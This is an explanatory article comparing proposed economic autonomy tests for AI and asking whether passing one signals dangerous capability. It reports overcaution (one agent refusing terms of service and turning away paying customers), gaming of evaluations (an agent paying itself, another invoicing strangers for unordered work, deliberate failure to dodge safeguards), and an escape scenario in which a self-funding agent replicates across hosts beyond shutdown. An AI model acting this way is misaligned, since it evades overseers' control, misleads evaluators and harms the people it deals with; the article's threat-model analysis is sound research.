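# Economic autonomy tests as thresholds for dangerous AI capability

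## What is an economic autonomy test, and why might passing one signal danger?

An AI system passes an economic autonomy test by earning money, doing a paid job or running a business with little human help. Technologists and AI researchers have proposed several versions since the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested one in 2005. Some of them want to measure progress in AI, while others want to use a pass as a warning to developers or governments that a system now needs special precautions. A test that measures progress well can still be a poor warning of danger.

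A recent example is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, started the contest on 30 November 2026 with three leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each model launched five businesses, and each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a browser and an email address. The models could not send unsolicited sales messages, and they had to sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

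After 77 hours, the 15 businesses had made 12 sales, taken in $825.91 and lost $2,742. None made a profit. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, mostly permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent so heavily on advertising that it finished second. GPT-6.2 Astra, which sold nothing, won with an average loss of $89 per business.

This should reassure people only if turning a profit is connected to being dangerous. That connection is not obvious, because harmless businesses such as car washes also turn a profit.

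### Three kinds of test

All of these test AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a browser or a bank account, to take many steps towards a goal. A chatbot cannot pass just by writing a good business plan.

Some tests ask the agent to earn money and leave the method largely open. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and one instruction: "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). He proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

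Other tests assess whether the AI can hold a job. An employer decides what needs doing, supplies the tools and judges the result, so the AI needs neither capital nor customers. One example is Nilsson's employment test, which measures AI by the share of human jobs it can perform acceptably.

A third kind of test puts the AI in charge of a business to see whether it can keep the business running. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to stock popular products, make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of a similar business and scores each model on its final bank balance.

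The categories overlap. Suleyman, for example, sets a profit target and also specifies the type of business that must reach it. But the differences matter, because trading currencies at a profit is no evidence that an AI could replace an accountant. Some arguments about danger also depend on an AI trading for itself, while others depend on it replacing workers.

### A label or an alarm

People often use economic tests to say when AI has reached a certain stage, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, two of which are economic. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Suleyman's test marks a stage before AGI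 that he calls artificial capable intelligence. The paper sorts systems into levels by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It places Suleyman's idea at "Competent AGI", which means matching at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It places OpenAI's two levels higher, so two definitions that both appeal to economic success describe systems with quite different abilities.

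A capability threshold does another job. It is a level of ability which, once reached, triggers safeguards, a pause or a legal duty. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such abilities tripwires and gives the commitment behind them a simple form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that has adopted commitments of this kind, and he discloses the financial interest.)

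Suleyman treats his test as both a label for a stage of AI development and a warning, two uses that are easy to conflate. He introduces it as a replacement for the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation. He also says it will act as a warning, and that there should probably be a pause before anyone makes such a system live. Timing errors have very different consequences in the two cases. Applying a label a year early means only that some commentators were wrong, whereas a warning that comes a year early leads a company to shelve a useful product for no reason, and one that comes late leaves people without safeguards when they need them.

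Ability also differs from adoption. An AI may be able to do a job that nobody gives it because the law requires a licensed human, customers object, or no manager has got round to it. For this reason, Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system could do, not on where anyone has deployed it. Some economic measures depend on adoption anyway. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, mentions leaked documents according to which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. A company could reach that figure by selling an assistant with modest abilities to very many people.

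Tests that ask an AI to earn money in a real market cannot cleanly separate its ability from other people's willingness to buy. In the Andon Labs contest, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7 percent of advertising clicks into purchases, against about 4 percent for a typical human-run business. Its offers may have been worse, or buyers may have been wary of a three-day-old shop. Results also depend on what the AI is willing to do. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and read the rule on 24-hour delivery so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Its zero sales are evidence of caution at least as much as of inability.

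### From earning power to danger

Why would anyone treat commercial success as a danger sign? There are four main arguments, and they need different things to be true.

One concerns the off switch. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, start from the observation that today's agents stop when the human sponsor stops paying for them. They then describe how an agent might escape that dependence:

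1. The agent earns enough to cover the full cost of running it.
2. It controls the money itself, for instance in a cryptocurrency wallet, and can buy computing power with it.
3. It uses some of the money to start copies of itself with other hosting companies.
4. New copies appear faster than anyone can take old ones down.
5. No single person or company, the original owner included, can now switch it off.

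An earnings test provides evidence about step 1 and perhaps step 2, but almost everything alarming in the conclusion comes from steps 3 and 4. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that covers its own costs but runs on one host can still be disabled by shutting down that instance, however much money it has. The Bottleneck Labs experiment provides a small example. When strangers began to complain about one agent's emails, the staff halted the run and voided its invoices. Having its own bank account did not free the agent from its owner's control.

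Even step 1 is harder to establish than it looks from a profit figure. Faisal notes that the losses in the Andon Labs contest exclude the cost of the computing power that ran the models. That cost can be much larger than all the others combined. The Bottleneck Labs agents, for example, used about $2,800 worth of model calls and spent only $360 on everything else. An agent could therefore rank first by profit while its sponsor paid most of its costs.

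The argument is somewhat stronger if agents can copy themselves. Qu and colleagues think that cloud companies and governments could make self-funding agents rarer but not rule them out, because an agent can spread across providers and jurisdictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that among copies that replicate and adapt, those that make money more efficiently will tend to displace the others. Earnings would then pay for more copies, but the ability to earn money is still poor evidence that an agent can copy itself.

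A more general worry is that an AI that can earn money can buy things that may increase its capacity to do harm. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) warned early on that copies of an AI outside human control could spend money to increase their numbers, run faster, improve their own software and possibly train more advanced successors. Qu and colleagues add that an AI could pay for labour, and they imagine an agent that recruits contractors to distribute drugs. A platform called RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks. Karnofsky worries that highly persuasive AI could make it much easier to convert wealth or computing power into political power.

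The danger depends on how much money the AI has and whether that amount keeps growing. Many people and firms have a million dollars, but very few could cause a catastrophe with it. So the argument works only if the AI can either compound its earnings or find something unusually harmful for sale at a modest price. One successful run doesn't show that it can do either. For example, an AI might turn $100,000 into $1 million by spotting a gap in the market for garden furniture, then find that the gap has closed when it tries to turn the $1 million into $10 million.

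An AI would also need to find someone willing to sell to it. Qu and colleagues point out that agents are not legal persons and therefore struggle to use ordinary banks, which is why their scenario relies on cryptocurrency. Suleyman's test allows a human to open the bank account and sign the contracts, so it removes one of the main obstacles that an AI buying computing power or labour for itself would face.

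Such an AI could also dramatically accelerate AI research. Karnofsky estimates that the top frontier AI teams have no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. If an AI could do these people's work, a company could run many copies of it, which might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of staff. New systems might then develop dangerous goals before anyone knew how to detect them, and a country or company a few months ahead might gain a decisive lead.

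Karnofsky's tripwire for this danger is close to an employment test. It is met when AI can do all the tasks of the major research teams at a top AI company "for similar total costs", counting salaries, benefits and computing power. A job test and a danger test nearly coincide here because the job is AI research. An AI that could do the work of every travel agent and paralegal in the world would be no closer to the tripwire as a result. If a test counted the share of all jobs automated, the few hundred that matter would barely affect the result because millions of others would be counted too.

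The claim that more researchers would lead to much faster progress is the step most open to doubt. Research also needs experiments, and Karnofsky notes, when discussing how to test for this ability, that key tasks may take months and need large computing budgets. A hundred thousand extra researchers sharing the same computers would spend much of their time waiting to use them. His alternative wording of the tripwire avoids this problem because the trigger is a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022 to 2024, whatever the cause.

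The last argument applies even if no AI goes rogue and no owner is a criminal. People have bargaining power partly because employers need their work and would lose it if they quit or went on strike. An AI that can do most jobs gives employers an alternative, so wages fall. Qu and colleagues take the argument about this far, expecting agents that work around the clock and copy themselves cheaply to push down pay for standardised digital work, with entry-level and mid-level remote programmers among the first affected. The political version adds that governments also listen to people whose labour and taxes they depend on, and that a population whose work nobody needs will gradually lose political influence.

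That further step is the weak one, because political weight does not rest on work alone. Retired people do hardly any paid work, yet politicians try hard to win their votes. A defender can reply that pensioners live in societies where other people's labour still counts, and that nobody knows how voting rights would fare in a society where no one's labour did. This is a fair reply, but it turns a claim about AI into a claim about how durable democratic institutions are, and we can learn little about that by testing an AI.

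The bargaining argument, unlike the others, also depends on adoption. An AI that can copy itself across the internet is dangerous before any employer uses it, but an AI that can do most jobs does not reduce workers' pay until employers use it or can credibly threaten to. A test of ability would therefore signal this danger early, perhaps by many years. Employment and wage statistics would track it more closely.

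### Would the same skills win elections?

Suleyman claims more broadly that an AI able to pass his test would also be able to help win elections, run infrastructure, take enemy territory, degrade rivals and hack into their core systems. On this view, the danger comes from a general ability to get things done, and making a million dollars is a convenient way to test for it.

The idea that passing an economic autonomy test signals danger has some merit. To pass, an AI would have to research and design a product, negotiate with manufacturers, arrange delivery and run a marketing campaign, all in pursuit of a single goal. An election campaign also needs planning, negotiation and marketing. If those skills were the hard part of both tasks, passing the test would be decent evidence that an AI could also run a successful election campaign.

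But the claim assumes that these skills are what is scarce, which is doubtful for most of the list. Breaking into a well-defended computer network takes specialised technical skill that no retailer needs, and taking territory takes soldiers or weapons. A rival under attack also resists, for example by changing its passwords and calling the police, whereas a customer wants the sale to go through. The claim also assumes that an AI willing to sell lamps would be equally willing to sabotage a power station, although developers train models to refuse some requests and not others. Karnofsky more cautiously proposes separate tripwires for persuasion and cyber operations, each with its own test, which would be unnecessary if a single test of commercial skill covered both.

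### What a sound threshold needs

A threshold that triggers demanding safeguards should be linked to harm. Karnofsky asks for a plausible account of how a model with the capability would cause damage. The account must show that, without difficult protections, there would be a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The ability to commit fraud might not meet this standard, because banks may respond to early incidents by improving their defences before losses grow very large. Karnofsky's four areas of concern include the ability of AI to accumulate significant resources without human involvement, but none of his six proposed tripwires is about earning money.

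An AI that fails the test should also be reasonably safe, but economic tests are a poor guide to this. The seven Bottleneck Labs agents earned nothing from customers, yet they sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam to job seekers. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated businesses run by AI agents and found that financial pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, including harmful ones. An agent that is losing money may therefore be more dangerous than one that is doing well.

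A threshold also has to be measurable, which is the main appeal of economic tests, since anyone can read a bank balance. Karnofsky recommends that each tripwire come with a "limit eval", the hardest and most realistic test that anyone could run, and giving an AI real money to use in a real market is a good candidate. But the resulting balance is noisy. Andon Labs ran five businesses per model for just over three days in the weeks before Christmas, and one lucky product could have changed the ranking. Simulations are easier to repeat but may overstate the models' ability. In *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished its simulated year with about $15,500 on average over five runs, while its successor sold nothing in the real contest.

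Economic autonomy tests can also be gamed. Bottleneck Labs had to exclude $5 from its revenue figures because the agent running on Grok 4.5 had paid the money to itself. Another agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. If a few of them had paid by mistake, a naive scorer would have counted the payments as signs of a promising business. Morris and colleagues anticipated this problem when they criticised Suleyman's test for targeting profit alone. A developer or an AI that wants to avoid safeguards can also fail the test on purpose, because losing money is easy.

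Finally, a threshold must give people enough warning to act. Suleyman wants a conversation and probably a pause before anyone makes a system of this kind live. But an AI can pass his test only by operating live, with real suppliers and customers, for several months. By the time it has made the million dollars, it is too late for that pause, and other developers may have comparable systems. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests watching for the lesser abilities that come before the dangerous one. For an economic test, these might include keeping accurate accounts for a month or finding a first paying customer without help. A developer could check for them with little effort before release, but only if someone had first shown which of them come before the danger.

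## Who has proposed such tests, and what exactly do they require?

The best-known economic autonomy tests come from an academic computer scientist, several technology executives and the lawyers who wrote a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Most of the tests are only a sentence or two long, so they rarely specify how much help a system may have or who judges the result. Details like these can decide whether the system passes.

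### Nilsson's employment test (2005)

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, wanted to replace the Turing test with an employment test, which measures the share of human jobs that machines can perform "acceptably". His sample of 22 jobs, which the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, has reprinted, includes computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied that humans do all of them, so human-level AI must mean AI that can do them too.

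Nilsson then relaxed one condition, requiring only that an AI be able to automate a job, according to *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He reasoned that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy whip manufacturing did. An AI that could do a receptionist's work counts even if every receptionist is still employed.

This makes the test one of ability, but somebody then has to design an examination. No examination would be needed if hotels had already run for a year with AI receptionists and the guests kept coming back, because that would show that AI could do the job. MIRI suggests listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. No single human could pass a long list of such exams, but MIRI argues that many unusually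 skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AI with a near-perfect memory would learn much faster.

Nilsson set no time limit, did not say how much human help is allowed and did not define "acceptably". He also set no limit on cost, so a machine that did a paralegal's work at ten times a paralegal's salary would count, even though no law firm would buy it. In contrast, the economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the Foresight Institute's post, describes machines that do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to live on.

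It is also unclear whether one system must do everything. Nilsson wrote of "AI programs" in the plural, which seems to allow 22 separate programs with one job each. MIRI calls a bundle of narrow programs a "Kludge AI" and does not count it as generally intelligent, because it could not necessarily apply what it learned in one field to another. The difference matters for safety because a single system that had learned all 22 jobs might well learn another against its developers' wishes, whereas 22 specialised programs will probably never do a twenty-third.

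Nilsson presented the test as a way to recognise intelligence. One of his lecture slides lists it next to the Turing test under the question of how we would know whether a computational system is intelligent. The test would have an obvious gap as an alarm for dangerous capability, because at least eight of his 22 jobs are manual. An AI without a body could do at most 14 of the 22, or 64 percent, even if it were the world's best hacker and best AI researcher.

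### The OpenAI Charter (2018)

OpenAI's Charter sets a higher standard than Nilsson's test, which requires only that machines do a job acceptably. Under the Charter, AGI must be "highly autonomous" and outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter doesn't specify a deadline, a judge or a method of measurement. It also leaves open whether "most" refers to job titles, workers or wages, which can change the result considerably.

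It is unclear what kinds of work OpenAI's definition covers. Taken literally, "economically valuable work" includes roofing and dishwashing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include such physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as an AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version leaves out physical work and requires the AI only to match people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work. A system could easily meet one of these definitions but not another.

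In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The aim is to avoid a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

This commitment would take effect before AGI exists, so it could give people time to act. But it depends on a forecast of a rival's success rather than on a test result, and OpenAI would have to judge the rival's odds and whether the rival was careful enough. The company says it will work out the specifics case by case. An outsider would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

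### Suleyman's modern Turing test (2023 and 2026)

Suleyman replaced this broad comparison with a single assignment, in which the AI receives $100,000 and the instruction to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The product must be the AI's own original idea, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*. A human may open the bank account, sign contracts, and give approval at "various points".

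This is much more specific than the Charter, but anyone who tried to run the test would soon have questions:

- **Does "make $1 million" mean sales or profit?** A shop with a 10 percent profit margin that sells $1 million of goods has made only $100,000.
- **How long is "a few months"?** Growing $100,000 into $1 million takes growth of about 47 percent a month over six months, but about 115 percent a month over three.
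- **How many approvals are allowed?** If the AI suggests ten products and a human rejects the nine bad ones, much of the commercial judgement is the human's.
- **How many attempts does the AI get?** One success means much less if a developer ran a hundred copies and reported the best.

Suleyman wrote in July 2023 that something like this could be as little as two years away. He thought much of what it required already existed, but AI still needed a reliable memory and had to get better at combining many smaller goals into one long plan. The two years ended in July 2025, and the models in Andon Labs' contest of late 2026 were still losing money, though they had far less capital and time than he proposed.

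He chose a business task because it would show what an AI can do in the world, which he considered more important than whether it is intelligent. He expected a system that passed to be able to lobby, sell, manufacture, hire and plan for a company under a small team of human managers. The test is reasonably well designed to support this economic claim, since running a shop involves several of those activities. It is less suited to his further claims about war and hacking.

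In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, restated the test. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he asked whether an agent could take $100,000 "and legally turn it into $1 million". The word "legally" improves the test, because the original instruction did not rule out crimes such as selling counterfeit goods. But the new wording omits the retail platform and the deadline, so an agent could pass without the planning and negotiation that Suleyman originally wanted to test. Without a deadline, it could buy an index fund that returns 7 percent a year and wait 34 years. Without the retail platform, it could stake everything on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake, and pass one time in ten.

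The test's purpose also seems to have shifted. He called it a warning in 2023, but in 2026 he described artificial capable intelligence, his name for AI that can pass the test, as the next big milestone on the way to AGI.

### What Morris and colleagues make of economic definitions

Morris and colleagues assess both the Charter and Suleyman's test. They like that the Charter defines AGI by what a system can do rather than how it thinks, and that economic value offers a possible way to measure it. Their main objection is that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They concede that the market may reward these indirectly, since creative people sell novels and emotional intelligence may help someone succeed as a chief executive, but they doubt that economic value covers all of intelligence.

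Morris and colleagues consider Suleyman's test narrower than the Charter, and it is, since running an online shop is one kind of work among thousands. But they approve of its focus on a complex, multi-step task that people value. Many AI benchmarks consist of questions that are easy to mark but unlike anything people do at work. Morris and colleagues would rather use realistic tasks, including ones whose value is social or artistic, even if they are harder to score.

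"Levels of AGI" proposes a scale of levels, which would avoid arguments about a single threshold but is still vague. The paper acknowledges that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, and it does not supply one. The "most cognitive tasks" that a Competent AGI must master are no easier to count than "most economically valuable work".

They point out that the order in which an AI acquires skills may matter for safety, and that strong knowledge of chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination. A single total, whether in dollars or jobs, doesn't show which skills a system has. Two systems that could each do 40 percent of all jobs would get the same score, even if one could do mainly bookkeeping and translation and the other mainly chemistry and computer security.

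### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft (2019–2026)

For almost seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on a definition of AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs how the wording changed. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

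The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It repeats the Charter's definition almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The main difference is that the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular, which appears to exclude a collection of narrow programs.

The companies adopted a more concrete test in 2023. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure refers to profits, although Anthony Aguirre's summary describes it as revenue. The difference is large because, according to The Decoder's *The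 true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The reports leave unclear whether the systems must actually generate the profits or only be able to. In the passage that Willison quotes, the ability is enough. The Decoder, summarising the same story, wrote that the systems must outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns. If ability is enough, OpenAI could have declared AGI based on a convincing forecast. If the systems must actually generate the profits, the definition depends on sales, and OpenAI might have had to wait many years after building a system that could do everything a human can.

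Neither reading has much to do with intelligence or danger. The $100 billion was the most that early investors could receive under their agreements with OpenAI, so different agreements would have produced a different definition of AGI. Microsoft alone aimed for a return of $92 billion on its early investments, according to 2023 planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The clause makes sense as a promise that investors would be paid before the rules changed.

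The clause also gave the two companies opposite incentives. OpenAI could free itself from its obligations by declaring AGI early, and until October 2025 it alone could declare it. Fortune wrote that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI would do so prematurely. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft withheld approval of OpenAI's restructuring plan during 2025 because it wanted the clause removed.

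Microsoft and OpenAI reached a compromise on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, but the company published neither a definition for the panel to apply nor the criteria for choosing its members. The compromise also reduced the stakes by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, that would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, along with Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if those rights had not already expired in 2030.

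The panel's role lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement, which Microsoft also published, did not mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported outright that it was gone.

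Both companies have confirmed the 2025 panel and the new 2026 terms in public statements. The $100 billion figure comes from press reports of documents that neither company has published.

This is the closest an economic definition of AGI has come to being used as a trigger, and both companies eventually preferred fixed dates. It is limited evidence about safety thresholds, because the clause would have changed commercial rights rather than protected the public. But it does show how much depends on who declares that a threshold has been met. A safety threshold would reverse OpenAI's incentive, because a developer that had to pause after declaring AGI would want to declare it as late as possible.

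### Mann's economic Turing test (2025)

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI because AGI has too many competing definitions and he cares whether AI is transforming the economy and society. *Economic Turing Test*, a summary of his remarks in an interview, describes his proposed test. An employer hires an AI agent for a particular job for one to three months, and the agent passes for that job if the employer learns only at the end that it was a machine. AI counts as transformative when it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money paid for them. Mann compares the selection of jobs to the basket of goods that economists use to compare prices between countries. Citing the forecasts in a report called AI 2027, he gave even odds of reaching the threshold by about 2028.

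The proposal has a clear advantage over the Charter, because an employer who pays for three months of work has a good reason to notice if the work is bad. The AI presumably gets the same instructions and feedback as a human contractor, though Mann does not specify this. He also does not say how good the work must be. Employers sometimes keep mediocre people for three months, so an AI no better than them might pass. Three months is also too short to judge some work, such as structural engineering, where mistakes may take years to appear.

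The employer must also believe that the worker is human, so an AI that disclosed what it was could not take the test in this form, however good its work was. This requirement is strange for a test of productivity but more relevant to a test of danger, since the ability to pose as a human for months would be useful to an AI committing fraud. However, the test would not separate that ability from skill at the job.

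Mann also suggests an economy-wide indicator, growth in world output of more than about 10 percent a year. At the current rate of around 3 percent, the world economy doubles in about 23 years, while at 10 percent it would double in about seven. The summary lists the objection that an AI may be able to do half of all jobs long before organisations are ready to employ it. Critics also call the 50 percent line arbitrary and argue that weighting by money favours office work, where AI has advanced fastest. Mann replies that the exact threshold matters less than whether AI is producing very large changes in output and society. That is a reasonable defence of a rough indicator, but a law or safety policy that triggers a pause needs an exact threshold.

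### Shipper's always-on agent (2025)

Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, proposes in its *Toward a Definition of AGI* that we will have AGI when "it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". He compares AI to a child who can manage without a parent for a few seconds at first, then for hours, and eventually altogether. The coding and research agents available when he wrote could work for 5 to 20 minutes at a stretch.

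Shipper objects that the Charter's target keeps moving, because people will invent new kinds of valuable work to do with AI, and an AI will then have to master that work too before it counts as AGI. He argues that his own test is easy to observe, because people either leave their agents on or they don't. He expects that a passing agent would need to learn from experience, manage its memory, set and pursue its own goals, contact its user when necessary and be reliable enough to trust. He deliberately sets no technical standard for any of these.

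Whether an agent is worth running depends on the price of computing as well as on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour to run, or $17,520 a year, and saves its owner $5,000 a year. It fails the test. If the price of computing falls by 90 percent, the same agent costs $1,752 a year and passes with no new abilities. A rise in electricity prices could then make it fail again, although Shipper calls his threshold irreversible. One of his readers, Stefan Wirth, pointed out that being always on doesn't make servers and fridges intelligent.

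Shipper does not specify how many people must keep their agents running or how much the agents must do on their own. An agent that passes the test is not self-funding, because its owner pays the bills. The owner can also interrupt it at any time.

Passing the test would be an ambiguous warning sign. An agent that sets its own goals and works for weeks without supervision has abilities that worry safety researchers. But Shipper expects people to leave an agent running only if they are confident that it will not cause harm or make costly mistakes, so a pass would also show that users consider the agent safe. Their confidence could be misplaced if they have stopped checking what the agent does.

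### Ng's Turing-AGI test (2026)

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, has the opposite worry from Suleyman. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies exaggerate how close they are to AGI by using definitions that are too easy to meet. He has seen this mislead high-school students, who avoid subjects they expect AI to make pointless, and chief executives deciding where to invest.

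His test works as follows:

1. A judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely and does not reveal it in advance.
2. The AI gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as a browser and Zoom.
3. The judge may train it first, for example as a call-centre operator, and then have it take calls with continuing feedback.
4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

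Keeping the task secret addresses a weakness in MIRI's idea of vocational exams. Once a list of exams is public, developers can tune their systems to it, as Ng says they do with almost all current benchmarks. Ng also drops the requirement that the AI pass for human. In the Loebner Prize, which put the original Turing test into practice, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges, though no employer wants that skill.

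Ng's test is much easier to pass than his definition of AGI implies. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can, but a system passes his test by doing the one job that the judge chooses. A system that is good at call-centre work might pass with one judge and fail with another who chose bookkeeping. Ng could fix this by requiring systems to pass with many judges who choose different tasks, but he does not say how many he would want.

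Ng writes that if every AI system fails the test, "that will be a good thing", because it would calm exaggerated expectations and reduce the risk of an investment bubble. This is a sensible aim, but it calls for a demanding test, whereas a test meant to warn of danger has to be triggered early, even if that means some false alarms.

### Milestones and warnings

Of these authors, only Suleyman explicitly presented his test as a warning, which he did in 2023. OpenAI linked its definition to a safety commitment, but the commitment depends on a forecast about a rival. Nilsson, Mann, Shipper and Ng proposed milestones, although Mann's is as much about social upheaval as AI progress. None of these authors lists specific safeguards that a developer must have in place once a system passes, as Karnofsky's tripwires would require.

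| Test | Pass condition | Human help allowed | Time limit | Main points left undefined | Intended as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | Can do the jobs people ordinarily do; the share of jobs measures progress | Not stated | None | "Acceptably"; cost; one system or many | Milestone |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Little, since the system is "highly autonomous" | None | "Most"; physical work; who judges | Milestone, with a related safety commitment |
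| Modern Turing test (July 2023) | Makes $1 million from $100,000 on a retail web platform | Approving steps, opening the bank account, signing contracts | "A few months" | Sales or profit; number of approvals and attempts | Warning and milestone |
| Modern Turing test, restated (January 2026) | Legally turns $100,000 into $1 million | Not stated | None | Permitted methods; number of attempts | Milestone |
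| OpenAI–Microsoft contract (2023, as reported) | Can generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Not stated | None | Whether the profits must actually arrive | Commercial trigger |
| Economic Turing test (2025) | Employers take it for a human hire in half of jobs, weighted by money | Not stated; presumably what a human contractor gets | One to three months per job | Quality of work; which jobs to include | Milestone |
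| Always-on agent (2025) | Worth keeping on continuously | Owner pays and can interrupt | None | How many users; how much unsupervised work | Milestone |
| Turing-AGI test (2026) | Does a judge's undisclosed remote work as well as a skilled human | Training and feedback | Several days | Number of tasks and judges | Milestone, to counter hype |

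## How do you turn "most jobs" into a number?

To check whether an AI can do "most economically valuable work" or half of all jobs, someone has to choose a list of jobs, then decide which of them the AI can do and how much each one counts. The same AI can pass or fail depending on these choices. Researchers in the US usually take their list from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and their pay and employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

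### How O\*NET describes a job

O\*NET has 1,016 occupational titles and collects detailed data on 923 of them, according to its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. Each of those 923 has a list of task statements, which are short descriptions of what the worker does. One for casino cashiers is "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons". *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 19,265 tasks, or about 20 per occupation.

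The data come mostly from workers. According to a filing by O\*NET staff to the US budget office, their contractor picks workplaces from a commercial list of about 18 million and surveys employees there. For occupations that are small, new or hard to find, it recruits experts instead, meaning people with at least five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor. The contractor wants 20 completed copies of each questionnaire per occupation and may stop looking once it is sure of getting 15. That is probably enough to describe a typical bookkeeper, but it gives little information about how bookkeepers differ. Response rates have been falling, so the programme relies more on experts than it used to.

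Every task gets ratings for importance, frequency and relevance to the job. The main releases come out about once a year, and recent ones have each updated these ratings for 78 to 100 occupations. At that pace, updating every occupation takes roughly a decade, so some task lists describe jobs as they were before chatbots existed.

The rules for the lists also change. O\*NET used to keep a task if its relevance rating was at least 10 percent, but raised the minimum to 25 percent in release 29.0. This affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, in addition to the 80 occupations due for an update. The new minimum could have raised or lowered an AI's score on those occupations without any change in the AI.

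O\*NET doesn't supply the headcounts and wages needed to weight the jobs. To add them, researchers match its occupation codes to those in the BLS employment and wage survey, using a conversion table that the BLS recommends.

### What the data leave out

Unpaid work does not count, so a parent who looks after children at home adds nothing to the statistics, although a childminder doing the same work adds one worker and one salary. Eloundou and colleagues note that the BLS data also mostly leave out self-employed people, undocumented workers and the informal economy. This is a problem for a danger test because crime is informal work too, and an AI that could replace an entire ransomware gang would not score any higher for it.

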